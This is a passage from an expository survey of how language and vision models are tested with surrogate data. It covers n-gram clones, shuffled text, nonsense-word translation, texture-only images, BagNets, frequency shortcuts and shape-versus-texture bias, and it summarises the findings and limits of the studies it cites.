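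### Learning on the clones

Rende and colleagues then trained ordinary models on real text and tested them on the clones. For a BERT model trained on TinyStories, the losses on all the clones were about the same until roughly step 6,000. The loss on the third-order clone changed little after step 10,000. The loss on the ninth-order clone fell until about step 30,000, and the losses on the 33rd-order clone and BERT's own samples were still falling when training ended at step 100,000.

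The order of learning was the same on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The loss curves separated after about 20 passes through the data, and the losses on the low-order clones stopped falling after about 60. For GPT-Neo, a small model that predicts the next token, the loss on low-order TinyStories clones levelled off within 500 steps while the loss on higher-order ones kept falling.

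These losses level off without a clear rise, unlike Pythia's losses on unigram and bigram text. The clones may simply be closer to real text, either because they include distant interactions or keep traces of the original sentences. A level curve means that later learning doesn't help with the low-order clone, but the model may still use everything it learned before.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

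The largest model tested directly with n-gram surrogates appears to be the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Newer studies mostly compare a model's predictions on real text with n-gram frequencies, which keeps the model from adapting to strange input during the test.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared n-gram frequencies with the predictions of more than 1,400 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion parameters. The predictions correlated most strongly with unigram frequencies at first, then with bigram frequencies, and so on up to 5-grams. The same sequence appeared in Mamba and RWKV, which are not transformers, though only in small versions with brief training. Larger models' predictions moved further from the low-order frequencies.

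The timing differs from that of the surrogate test. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that Pythia's correlation with bigram and trigram frequencies peaks at around step 1,000, which is when its loss on surrogate text is at a local maximum. This may be partly because loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, while correlation does not. A model could still favour roughly the same words as a bigram model but be too confident about them when the text makes no sense.

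Correlation has its own weakness, because n-gram probabilities of different orders overlap. For three tokens a, b and c in a row,

log p(c | a, b) = log p(c) + PMI(c; b) + PMI(c; a | b),

where PMI (pointwise mutual information) measures how much one token changes the probability of another. A model that knew only how common c is would still match part of the trigram probability. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports attempts to read each part from the internal activations of two language models. The unigram part was the easiest to recover, and the parts specific to bigrams and trigrams were much harder.

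How soon a model learns a statistic depends on the distance between the tokens as well as on how many tokens are involved. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, argue that a model can use a token n places back only once it has enough data to distinguish the correlation at that distance from chance. If the correlation shrinks as n^(−β) and the sampling noise as 1/√P, where P is the number of training tokens, the usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). Their predictions fit models they trained on TinyStories and WikiText. Some second-order statistics are therefore harder to learn than others, and a bigram surrogate includes only those between adjacent tokens.

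The evidence from the largest models is about unigrams. Liu and colleagues found the direction that encodes word frequencies in models from four families, with up to 405 billion parameters. In Pythia, this direction formed within a few hundred training steps, around the time of the trough on surrogate text. When given plenty of coherent context, larger models generally relied on it less than smaller ones did. In Llama-3.1-70B, λ even fell below zero, meaning the model suppressed common words.

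A model can also keep using bigrams after its overall predictions stop resembling them. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, searched trained models for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions with nearly all the other weights set to zero. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings had a correlation of 0.96 with bigram predictions, compared with 0.63 for the full model. The subnetworks' match to bigrams peaked more than 2,000 training steps after the full model's did.

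Finding such a subnetwork is weak evidence on its own, because Chang and Bergen also found good ones in random networks when they added trained embeddings. But removing the subnetworks from fully trained models made their predictions drastically worse. So a model whose loss on bigram text is rising may still rely on bigram statistics, along with other information.

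## What does shuffled text show about reliance on word order?

Shuffled text keeps the words of real text but puts them in a random order. If a model does as well with shuffled text as with the original, the words alone are enough for the task. Unlike bigram text, shuffled text can keep the tendency of related words to occur in the same sentence.

The result depends on what the researcher shuffles, as this passage of two sentences shows:

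| What moves | Example | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The dog chased a black cat. It climbed the nearest tree. | Everything |
| Words within each sentence | cat The black chased a dog. nearest the It tree climbed. | Which words share a sentence |
| Two-word blocks within each sentence | black cat chased a The dog. tree the nearest It climbed. | The same, plus the order inside each block |
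| Sentences within the passage | It climbed the nearest tree. The dog chased a black cat. | Word order within sentences |
| Words within the passage | tree a It black the climbed dog cat nearest chased The | Which words share a passage |
| Words across the whole corpus | of the said house was a. in and river the to. | How common each word is |

These shuffles don't form a scale from low-order to high-order statistics. Shuffling within sentences keeps the third-order fact that "dog", "chased" and "cat" occur in the same sentence, but loses the second-order fact that "black" comes directly before "cat".

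### Pre-training on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) trained copies of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter model that predicts hidden words. One copy learned from ordinary books and Wikipedia articles, and others learned from shuffled versions. They then fine-tuned every copy by training it further on labelled examples of each task, all in normal word order.

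The copy that had learned from shuffled sentences lost only 3.3 points on average across the language-understanding tasks that they scored by accuracy. Shuffling four-word blocks cost 1.3 points. A control that had learned from words drawn at random from the whole corpus lost 18 points. The table gives the accuracy on three of the tasks:

| Pre-training text | Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | Does one statement follow from another? (RTE) | Do two sentences mean the same? (PAWS) |
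|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
| Four-word blocks shuffled | 92.5% | 70.9% | 94.3% |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 90.4% | 68.5% | 89.7% |
| Words drawn from the whole corpus | 83.2% | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| Ordinary, but no position information | 83.2% | 54.8% | 57.2% |

Sinha and colleagues concluded that pre-training helps mostly by teaching a model which words occur together. But their experiment measures what a model can learn from shuffled text, and a RoBERTa trained on unshuffled text might still use word order.

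The result on PAWS is the most surprising, because that dataset contains pairs that differ only in word order, like "Anna drove from Leeds to York" and "Anna drove from York to Leeds". The model could have learned to use word order during fine-tuning, so Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well and tested the model on normal sentences. Accuracy hardly changed on two of the tasks but fell noticeably on the others, including PAWS and RTE. Those tasks do require some knowledge of word order, and the model had learned much of it during fine-tuning.

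Without fine-tuning, the shuffled model was much worse at grammar. In one test, a model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb when another noun stood between the verb and its subject, as in "The dogs near the tree bark". The ordinary model chose correctly 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The last row of the table is puzzling because the model trained on shuffled text did far better than a model trained without position embeddings on ordinary text. These embeddings are learned lists of numbers that mark the first place, the second place and so on, and a transformer of this type can't use word order without them. If shuffled text contains no information about order, they should be of little use to a model trained on it.

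### Order that survives the shuffle

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues offered an explanation in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022). The shuffled text still contained three forms of information about word order.

Shuffling whole words leaves some information about order in the text, because RoBERTa splits rare words into subwords. For example, "unshuffled" might become "un", "shuff" and "led". Sinha and colleagues shuffled words before splitting them, so the pieces of each word stayed together in order, and the model could still learn that neighbouring positions matter. When Ravishankar and colleagues trained small models on text that they had split before shuffling, the position embeddings showed much less of this local structure.

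Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance when shuffled. Sinha and colleagues moved every word to a new position, so "Dogs chase cats" could only become "chase cats Dogs" or "cats Dogs chase", each of which keeps one original pair. In a uniform shuffle of N different words, each neighbouring pair has a 1 in N chance of staying together in the same order, so a 5-word sentence keeps 20% of its pairs on average and a 25-word sentence keeps 4%.

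Sentence length carries information too. "Thank" often occurs in very short sentences, so even after shuffling it tends to be close to the start and end of a sentence. Ravishankar and colleagues showed this effect with random text that had no word order to begin with. The position embeddings showed a pattern when short and long sentences used different word frequency distributions, but not when all sentences used the same one.

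Another test of the full-sized models used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to a model's internal activations, to predict each word's position in an unshuffled sentence. The probe's R² was 0.68 for the ordinary model, 0.60 for the shuffled one and 0.03 for the one without position information. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average position. The ordinary and shuffled models both receive each word's position as part of their input, so they only have to preserve it for the probe to score well. The result therefore shows that the shuffled model retains position information, but not that it has learned which word orders are natural in English.

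Leakage from subwords alone probably can't explain most of the shuffled model's success. The corpus-wide control also consisted of whole words, so its subwords should have been in the right order too, yet it lost 18 points. Information about which words share a sentence therefore seems to help a great deal. Separating the two effects would require repeating the full experiment with shuffled subwords, because the small models in the reply were not meant for fine-tuning on these tasks.

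The other part of the reply was that the original tasks were too easy. Ravishankar and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on eight harder ones. The shuffled model lost an average of 1.75 points on two of these and 8.1 on the other six. One of the six asks what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." The answer is Sid, because Sid did the explaining, but the same words in another order could make it Mark. On this task the ordinary model scored 73.5%. Even after fine-tuning on ordinary sentences, the shuffled model scored 62.9%, no better than the model without position information.

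Shuffled language is also harder for text-generating models to learn. *Mission* (2024) describes GPT-2 models trained on altered versions of English. They predicted randomly shuffled sentences worst, sentences shuffled by a fixed rule better, and sentences whose words moved only within a small window better still. Random shuffling makes the next word harder for any model to predict, which explains part of this difference. A fixed, reversible rule adds no randomness, so the models' difficulty with those sentences is better evidence that they learn natural word order more easily.

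### Measuring the information lost

Task scores can't show how much useful information a shuffle removes, because a task may not need that information. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, measured this directly for next-word prediction. They altered the earlier part of a text, left the recent part intact, and measured how much of the earlier part's benefit to prediction remained.

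Their measure, ablated information, builds on the idea of usable information introduced earlier. It compares the losses of three models:

A = (L_altered − L_full) / (L_none − L_full).

L_full is the loss of a model that sees the earlier text intact, L_altered is the loss of one that sees an altered version, and L_none is the loss of one that sees none of it. A value of 0 means the alteration removed nothing useful, and 1 means it removed everything useful.

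Suppose the loss is 3.00 without the earlier text, 2.96 with it and 2.97 with a shuffled version. The earlier text lowers the loss by 0.04, and shuffling removes 0.01 of that reduction, so A is 0.01/0.04, or 25%.

Each of the three losses must come from a model trained with the same type of input it is tested on. If we gave the shuffled text to the model that had seen only intact text, its loss might be 3.02, and the formula would give 0.06/0.04, or 150%. But shuffled text can't contain less information than no text, so at least part of that increase must come from the unfamiliar input. A model trained with shuffled context can learn to use whatever information is left in it, or to ignore it, so its loss rises only because of lost information. As in the retraining tests described earlier, the result applies to the new model, not to an existing one.

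For each alteration, O'Connor and Andreas trained a new model with GPT-2's architecture on Wikipedia articles. They altered 512 tokens of context and measured how well the model predicted the 512 tokens that followed. They scored the first 256 of these in the mid-range condition and the last 256 in the long-range condition, where at least 256 intact tokens separated the altered text from the tokens being scored.

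| Change to the earlier text | Mid-range loss | Long-range loss |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle three-word blocks | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffle three-word blocks within sentences | 16% | 35% |
| Shuffle words within three-word blocks | 14% | 41% |
| Shuffle sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Replace with older text from the same document | 55% | 69% |

Shuffling all the words in the distant context removed nearly all its value, but reordering whole sentences did little harm. So the models were using the order of nearby words even in text hundreds of tokens back, but made little use of sentence order. Topic alone can't explain the context's value, because replacing it with older text from the same document worked poorly.

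These are percentages of a small benefit. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by only about 4%, so losing 84% of that benefit would raise perplexity by little more than 3%. The experiment also left the most recent words in order, so it provides little evidence about grammar within the sentence the model is predicting. O'Connor and Andreas moved whole words, so the subwords within each word stayed in order here too.

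They then repeated several tests with a model that had not trained on altered text. Shuffling words within three-word blocks, or moving those blocks within sentences, did fairly little harm at mid-range in both versions of the experiment. The two versions differed much more when words were deleted. Models trained on contexts containing only nouns lost just 20% of the usable information at mid-range. At long range, models trained on contexts with only the function words ("the", "of" and so on) removed predicted slightly better than those given the full text, which they attribute to less overfitting. The model without such training did much worse when words were missing, so a test without retraining would have greatly exaggerated the importance of the deleted words.

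### Scrambled input and newer models

Retraining today's largest models on shuffled text would be very expensive, so recent studies mostly shuffle the input to a model that is already trained. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) took the reasoning that three models from 2025 wrote before answering, shuffled its lines, words or tokens, and gave each model its own shuffled text. The model had to answer immediately, because otherwise it could solve the problem afresh. Given no reasoning text, DeepSeek-V3.1 solved 46% of the maths problems when it could write freely and none when it had to answer immediately.

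| Reasoning text | Maths: OLMo-3.1 | Maths: GPT-OSS | Maths: DeepSeek-V3.1 | Code: OLMo-3.1 | Code: GPT-OSS | Code: DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.0% | 91.3% | 88.7% | 55.9% | 50.3% | 63.5% |
| Lines shuffled | 78.0% | 90.9% | 89.7% | 46.3% | 43.4% | 61.0% |
| Words shuffled | 77.7% | 62.2% | 89.7% | 0.3% | 31.1% | 27.2% |
| Tokens shuffled | 1.3% | 3.3% | 16.3% | 12.8% | 27.5% | 20.8% |
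| Random words | 0.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% | 14.8% | 21.3% | 20.6% |

Chen, Liao and colleagues found that shuffling lines caused losses of less than half a point in maths but up to 9.6 points in code. They incorrectly summarise the loss as less than half a point in every subject.

Comparing maths with code suggests why shuffling sometimes does no harm. Each maths answer is a whole number below 1,000, which usually appears in the reasoning. Shuffling words leaves that number intact, so the model only has to find it. In the maths experiments, hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero, while hiding all the letters raised it by 4.7 points. Adding a false answer three times as often as the true one didn't lower accuracy, so the models weren't simply choosing the most frequent number. A model can't extract a program from shuffled text in the same way, because the order of a program's parts determines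 what it does. High scores on shuffled maths therefore show that a model can extract an answer when the steps are out of order, but not that it could have found the answer without those steps.

Shuffling tokens also breaks up words and numbers. In a related result, *Word Form Matters* (2025) reports that language models recover the meaning of words with scrambled letters mainly from the words' form, and do so less well as the scrambling increases.

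### Nonsense words in the original order

The opposite surrogate keeps the word order but replaces the content words. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching* (2026), Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas swapped nouns, verbs and other content words for random nonsense strings, but kept function words, punctuation, numbers and endings such as "-ed". They then asked language models to translate this "Jabberwockified" text, named after Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem, into English.

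"He dwushed a ghanc zawk" could mean almost anything on its own. Given a paragraph of similar nonsense made from an unpublished text, a model translated that sentence as "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second chair".

One possible explanation is that the model recognises a text from its training data. To rule this out, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tried a sports article on the day it was published. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified its subject as an American football player with a one-year, $12 million deal, but got the teams wrong. The text still had its original numbers, including 88 catches for 884 yards, which probably revealed the sport. This is a form of leakage if the aim is to test sentence structure alone.

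In *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*, Lupyan and Yang (2026) had GPT-5.1 translate 150 jabberwockified passages and measured how similar each translation's embedding was to that of the original passage. The average similarity was 0.59, compared with 0.43 between a translation and a random passage of the same genre. GPT-5.1 reproduced an excerpt from *Great Expectations* almost word for word, so memory clearly helps sometimes. In nine matched pairs, the average similarity was 0.69 for texts from the training data and 0.61 for new ones. That difference was not statistically reliable, but nine pairs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

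Replacing every content word with "BLANK" gave the same average similarity, even though it hid which nonsense words repeat. But similarity fell to 0.50 when Lupyan and Yang also replaced prepositions and auxiliary verbs, and to 0.48 when they put everything in lower case and removed the numbers. Their measure is imprecise in this middle range, where a translation with the right gist and wrong details can score the same as one with the wrong gist and some right details.

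These results show that order, function words, endings and punctuation together can be enough to recover a good deal of meaning. They don't show how much of this depends on order, because neither study shuffled the nonsense text. If shuffled sentences like "zawk a dwushed ghanc He" were just as easy to translate, the translation would depend on the function words and endings rather than on order.

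### Ignoring order or restoring it

A model that succeeds on shuffled sentences may not rely on word order, or it may reconstruct the original order from the words. "Rock throws the Sam" is easy to restore to "Sam throws the rock" because rocks don't throw people. But "John Sam beats" could come from either "Sam beats John" or "John beats Sam".

Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, trained a model to put shuffled sentences back in order. It was right 94.8% of the time on sentences of the first kind and 50.6% on the second. They then used it to estimate how much a shuffled sentence t reveals about the original s:

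PMI(s; t) = log₂ [q(s | t) / p(s)],

where p(s) is the probability of the sentence before seeing the shuffled words and q(s | t) is its probability afterwards. If the words raise the probability from one in a million to one half, the PMI is about 19 bits. If they raise it only to one in a thousand, it is about 10 bits.

RoBERTa tended to give the same answer to the original and the shuffled version when the PMI was high. We would expect this if the model restores the order, but the evidence is limited. The 95% interval for the average effect just includes zero, and the effect varied widely between tasks. Shuffling barely changed RoBERTa's judgements of sentiment, whatever the PMI. The words that reveal the order may also reveal the answer, in which case a model could ignore order and still show the same pattern.

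Sinha and colleagues had already considered whether their models might "unshuffle" text. They thought accurate reconstruction was unlikely, given the poor results on verb agreement. They also pointed out that a model can infer only the most likely order from the words, while the meaning depends on the actual order. A model that restores "man dog bit" to "dog bit man" will usually be right, but it will be wrong when the original was "man bit dog".

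Asking a model to restore the order is a more direct test, but ordinary sentences are hard to score because several orders may be acceptable. Kang, He and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* by using 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, each with only one accepted order. They gave twelve models every wrong order of each expression. Without step-by-step reasoning, the best model restored 31%, compared with about 4% for choosing at random among the other orders. Step-by-step reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 20% to 62%. The models often explained the meaning correctly even when they got the order wrong, so they could understand an expression without restoring its exact order.

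Longer texts allow far more possible orders. In *Language Re-generation*, Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to restore altered English to its original form. The models had learned only from altered English, and they included those trained on shuffled sentences for *Mission*. On fully shuffled sentences averaging about 12 words, the output matched the original exactly about 23% of the time. On sentences averaging 47 words, it almost never did, although it was still fluent. Fluent output is poor evidence that a model has recovered a shuffled text's original meaning. These were small models, and larger ones trained on ordinary English may do much better.

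A model that can restore the order of shuffled words when asked doesn't necessarily do so when answering other questions. A better test of whether a model ignores word order uses two natural sentences with the same words and different meanings, such as "Sam beats John" and "John beats Sam". A model that answers "Who won?" correctly for both must be using their order. If it gives the same answer to both, the cause can't be unfamiliar input, since both sentences are natural.

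Order also affects models' answers when it carries no information. *The Order Effect* (2025) reports that rearranging parts of the input, such as the answer choices in a multiple-choice question, almost always lowered accuracy, even in the strongest models tested.

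## How are texture-only images made, and what did they first show?

A texture-only image keeps the local patterns of a photograph, such as fur, bark or scales, but loses the arrangement of its parts. To make one, researchers need statistics that ignore position. They measure a pattern at every position and pool the results, for example by averaging, so they learn how common the pattern is but not where it occurs.

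A texture surrogate made from one goldfish photograph keeps the orange color and the scales, but may spread them over the whole image. A Gaussian clone, by contrast, keeps more orange in the middle of the frame if goldfish usually appear there.

The vision scientist Béla Julesz conjectured that the joint histograms of a texture's pixels, up to some order N, describe the texture completely. A second-order histogram records how often each pair of brightness values occurs at two pixels a fixed distance and direction apart. With 256 brightness levels, a second-order histogram has 65,536 entries for each distance and direction, and a third-order histogram has about 16.8 million for each arrangement of three pixels.

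Later models therefore measured filter responses instead of raw pixels. Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli used filters that respond to edges and bars of particular sizes and orientations, and hand-picked a set of statistics to summarize the responses. New images with the same statistics looked like the original for many textures but not all.

### The Gram matrix

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, replaced the hand-designed filters with those of VGG-19, a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects. Each layer of the network applies many filters at every position, and the grid of one filter's responses is its feature map. If F_ik is the response of filter i at position k, the layer's Gram matrix is

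G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

Suppose a layer has one filter for stripes and one for orange, and the image has four positions:

- stripes: (2, 0, 1, 0)
- orange: (1, 3, 0, 0)

The diagonal entries are 2² + 1² = 5 for stripes and 1² + 3² = 10 for orange. The off-diagonal entry is 2×1 + 0×3 + 1×0 + 0×0 = 2.

If we reverse the order of the positions, the maps become (0, 1, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 3, 1). The sums contain the same terms in a different order, so the entries are still 5, 10 and 2, as they would be after any rearrangement that moves both maps together. But if we rearrange only the orange map, to (3, 1, 0, 0), the off-diagonal entry rises to 6. The Gram matrix therefore preserves which features occur together, but not where they occur.

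Gatys and colleagues generate a new texture as follows:

1. Pass the original image through the network and compute the Gram matrix G^l of each chosen layer l.
2. Start with an image of random noise and compute its Gram matrices Ĝ^l.
3. Measure the mismatch in each layer, E_l = Σ_ij (G^l_ij − Ĝ^l_ij)² / (4N_l²M_l²), where N_l is the number of filters and M_l the number of positions. The total loss is Σ_l w_l E_l, where the weights w_l set the importance of each layer.
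4. Calculate how each pixel affects the loss, and adjust the pixels to reduce it. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the adjusted image until the matrices match closely.

When Gatys and colleagues matched only the lowest layer, the images had little structure, much like those from phase randomisation. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling layer gave textures almost indistinguishable from natural ones. When the source was a photograph of an object, the result kept small pieces of the object intact but scattered them. The pieces grew as more layers were matched, so "texture-only" is a matter of degree.

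A Gram matrix is a second-order statistic of the features. But each feature is a nonlinear function of many pixels, so matching the matrix also constrains higher-order statistics of the pixels. Texture-only images made this way therefore have no fixed place in the ranking of surrogates by the order of the statistics they match.

Texture-only images can also retain information about position. One source image had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near the same corner in the synthetic textures. VGG-19 surrounds its input with zeros, and some of its filters respond only along the resulting border, so their responses indicate where the edges are.

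Gram matrices also do not capture everything that people mean by texture. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) computed Gram matrices for 5,640 images that people had sorted into 47 categories, such as "striped" and "bumpy". For each of 12 networks, they grouped the images by the similarity of their Gram matrices. The best grouping gave about 2.7 bits of information about the human category, out of a possible 5.5. A classifier trained on the human labels might extract more information from the matrices.

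### Recognising texturised photographs

Gatys and colleagues found the first evidence that texture might be enough to recognise objects. They trained a linear classifier on the Gram matrices of ImageNet photographs, computed from the last pooling layer of VGG-19. The true label was among the classifier's five most likely labels for 87.7% of photographs (its top-5 accuracy), compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself. The Gram matrices therefore held nearly all the information needed for the task, but VGG-19 might still have used the arrangement of features.

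*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) tested an existing network, VGG-16, on texturised photographs. The network's accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 90.1% on the originals. People found the texturised images much harder.

This was a favourable test for VGG-16, because the method matches the kind of features VGG networks compute. If a network's later layers depend mostly on pooled versions of those features, matching them almost guarantees that its answers will stay the same. Brendel and Bethge noted that the method failed for ResNet and DenseNet, two newer and deeper types of network. The result therefore might not hold for them.

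### Classifying from small patches

Brendel and Bethge also built networks that could not use the arrangement of an image's parts. These BagNets are versions of ResNet-50 in which most filters cover one position instead of a 3 by 3 block, so each final feature depends on a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels on a side, out of a full image of 224 by 224 pixels. The network scores every patch for every class and averages the scores over the image.

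Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6% with 33-pixel patches and 80.5% with 17-pixel patches. The second figure is about the same as that of AlexNet, the network that popularised deep learning for images in 2012. Some of the most useful patches did not show the object. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch.

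BagNets show that small patches contain enough information for high accuracy on ImageNet, but not that ordinary networks classify in the same way. Brendel and Bethge therefore looked for similarities between the two. In a BagNet, the effects of hiding separate parts of an image add up. If hiding a bicycle's wheel removes 2 units of evidence and hiding its saddle removes 1, hiding both removes 3. The effects also roughly added up in VGG-16 when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart, but less so in deeper networks.

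They also hid the 100 small squares that a BagNet scored as most important, about 13% of the image. When the 9-pixel BagNet chose the squares, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class fell to 0.28. Squares chosen by the best of four methods that inspected ResNet-50 itself lowered it only to 0.38. ResNet-50 was therefore sensitive to many of the same local features, though it may have combined them differently.

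Some of these local features include shape as well as texture, since a patch 33 pixels wide can contain an eye or a beak. The results are therefore evidence about the distance over which networks combine information, and only indirectly about texture and shape.

### Training on filtered images

Researchers can also preserve what people recognise in an image, rather than remove it, and change other statistics. In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) removed some of the Fourier components of CIFAR-10 images. One filter kept only the low frequencies, about 37% of the components. The other removed each component with a probability of 10%, and the same components were removed from every image. Jo and Bengio judged by eye that the objects remained recognisable, but did not measure how accurately people recognised them.

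They trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested it on all three. The table gives the error rates:

| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested on low frequencies | Tested on randomly filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Randomly filtered | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

The network trained on low frequencies had an error rate of only 7.1% on images of the same kind, so the filter had removed little of the information needed for the task. But the network trained on the originals made more than three times as many errors on these images. It had learned either to rely on high frequencies or to use low frequencies in a way that failed when high ones were missing. The largest difference between test sets was 28 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 8 for photographs of house numbers.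 A 92-layer network gave similar results.

The experiment supports the claim that the networks' accuracy depended on statistics that matter little to people. Jo and Bengio drew a broader conclusion, that networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. Training on all three versions nearly removed the problem. Jo and Bengio suspected that this made the network only superficially robust to these particular filters, but they did not test it on a new filter.

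### Frequency shortcuts

In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) later looked for the frequencies that a network uses for each class. They removed one frequency at a time from the images of a class and measured how much the loss rose. They then kept only the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for that class.

A ResNet18 trained on ten ImageNet classes recognised 80% of zebras from these frequencies, compared with 96% in the original photographs. When Wang and colleagues kept the same frequencies in images of the other nine classes, the network labelled 12% of them as zebras, up from 0.2%. In the same test for container ships, it recognised 54% of the ships and wrongly labelled 19% of the other images as container ships. For most classes, the chosen frequencies were not enough for the network to recognise the images.

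They called such a set a frequency shortcut if it produced both many correct answers and many false alarms. The false alarms help to show that the frequencies themselves push the network towards the class. But both rates would also be high if the network tended to give that class as its answer for any strange image.

These shortcuts can consist of high frequencies as well as low ones. In artificial data where one class contained only the highest frequencies, networks learned that class first because it was the easiest to distinguish. In photographs, the frequencies the networks relied on could correspond to texture, shape or colour.

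In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for frequency shortcuts across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They tested random combinations of large blocks of frequencies, then searched within the best combinations using smaller and smaller blocks. This took about nine days of computing. Testing one frequency at a time would have taken almost a year, and can miss frequencies that matter only in combination. They found shortcuts in both convolutional networks and transformers. The shortcuts helped on new test sets that preserved most of the texture, but hurt on sketches, cartoons and other renditions. A test set can therefore make a model seem to generalise well because it contains the same shortcut as the training data.

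Models should use texture for some tasks, such as classifying tissue slides, fabrics and types of ground. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on such tasks relied mainly on a few of the lowest frequencies, which carry background features such as shading, although finer patterns were better predictors. Training and testing new networks without the lowest frequencies raised accuracy by up to 10% on ordinary test images and up to 40% on images with artificial fog. Some large pretrained models had the same weakness. The shortcut was coarser than texture, so a general preference for shape over texture would not have solved the problem.

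### Shape against texture

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that networks did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings. They recognised that this could be because images without texture are unfamiliar, so their main experiment used cue conflict images, which combine the shape of one class with the texture of another.

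They made the images by style transfer, an extension of the Gram-matrix method. It adjusts an image to minimise

a Σ (F − F^shape)² + b Σ_l w_l Σ (G^l − G^l,texture)².

The first term compares the generated image's feature maps with those of an object photograph, position by position, which preserves the object's layout. The second compares its Gram matrices with those of a texture image, regardless of where in the picture the features occur. The numbers a and b set the balance between the two terms. Combining a cat photograph with an elephant-skin texture produces a cat shape with grey, wrinkled skin. For this image, ResNet-50 gave the label "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%.

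Geirhos and colleagues used 160 objects on white backgrounds and 48 textures, from 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They selected only images that all four networks classified correctly, so that a failure to recognise one of the sources could not explain the results. They made five images for each of the 256 pairs of shape and texture categories, then left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image briefly and chose one of the 16 categories. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

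The measure, called shape bias, is

shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture),

where N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and N_texture the number that match the texture.

| Observer | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The shape-bias formula ignores answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. A network that gives 240 shape answers, 720 texture answers and 240 wrong answers has a shape bias of 25%. A network that gives 24 shape answers, 72 texture answers and 1,104 wrong answers has the same shape bias, though it recognises hardly anything. Many of the images were hard for both people and networks, so the percentages describe only part of their behaviour.

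People favored shape whatever their instructions. Those told to ignore texture gave almost the same answers as before, and those told to ignore shape still showed a substantial shape bias. The networks' texture bias, however, was weaker when Geirhos and colleagues filled an object's silhouette with another object's texture instead of using style transfer.

### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet to find out whether the bias came from the networks' design or their training data. They gave every ImageNet photograph the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. They used a different style-transfer method from the one in the cue-conflict test to avoid training the networks on the test's artefacts.

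The shape bias of ResNet-50 rose from 22% to 81% after training on these images. The same design can therefore favour either shape or texture, depending on the data. Top-5 accuracy shows what each kind of training taught the network:

| Training images | Tested on ImageNet | Tested on Stylized-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 92.9% | 16.4% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 82.6% | 79.0% |

The stylised images still contained most of the information needed for the task, but a network trained on ordinary photographs could not use it. The style transfer had removed local cues, as tests with BagNets confirmed. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches scored 70.0% when trained and tested on ordinary photographs, but only 10.0% when trained and tested on stylised ones.

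Training on both stylised images and ordinary photographs, then fine-tuning on the photographs, slightly improved accuracy on ImageNet. Joint training without the fine-tuning also reduced errors on images with noise, blur, bad weather and other corruptions. But training on stylised images alone did not reduce these errors overall and increased them for some types of blur, so a higher shape bias did not guarantee greater robustness.

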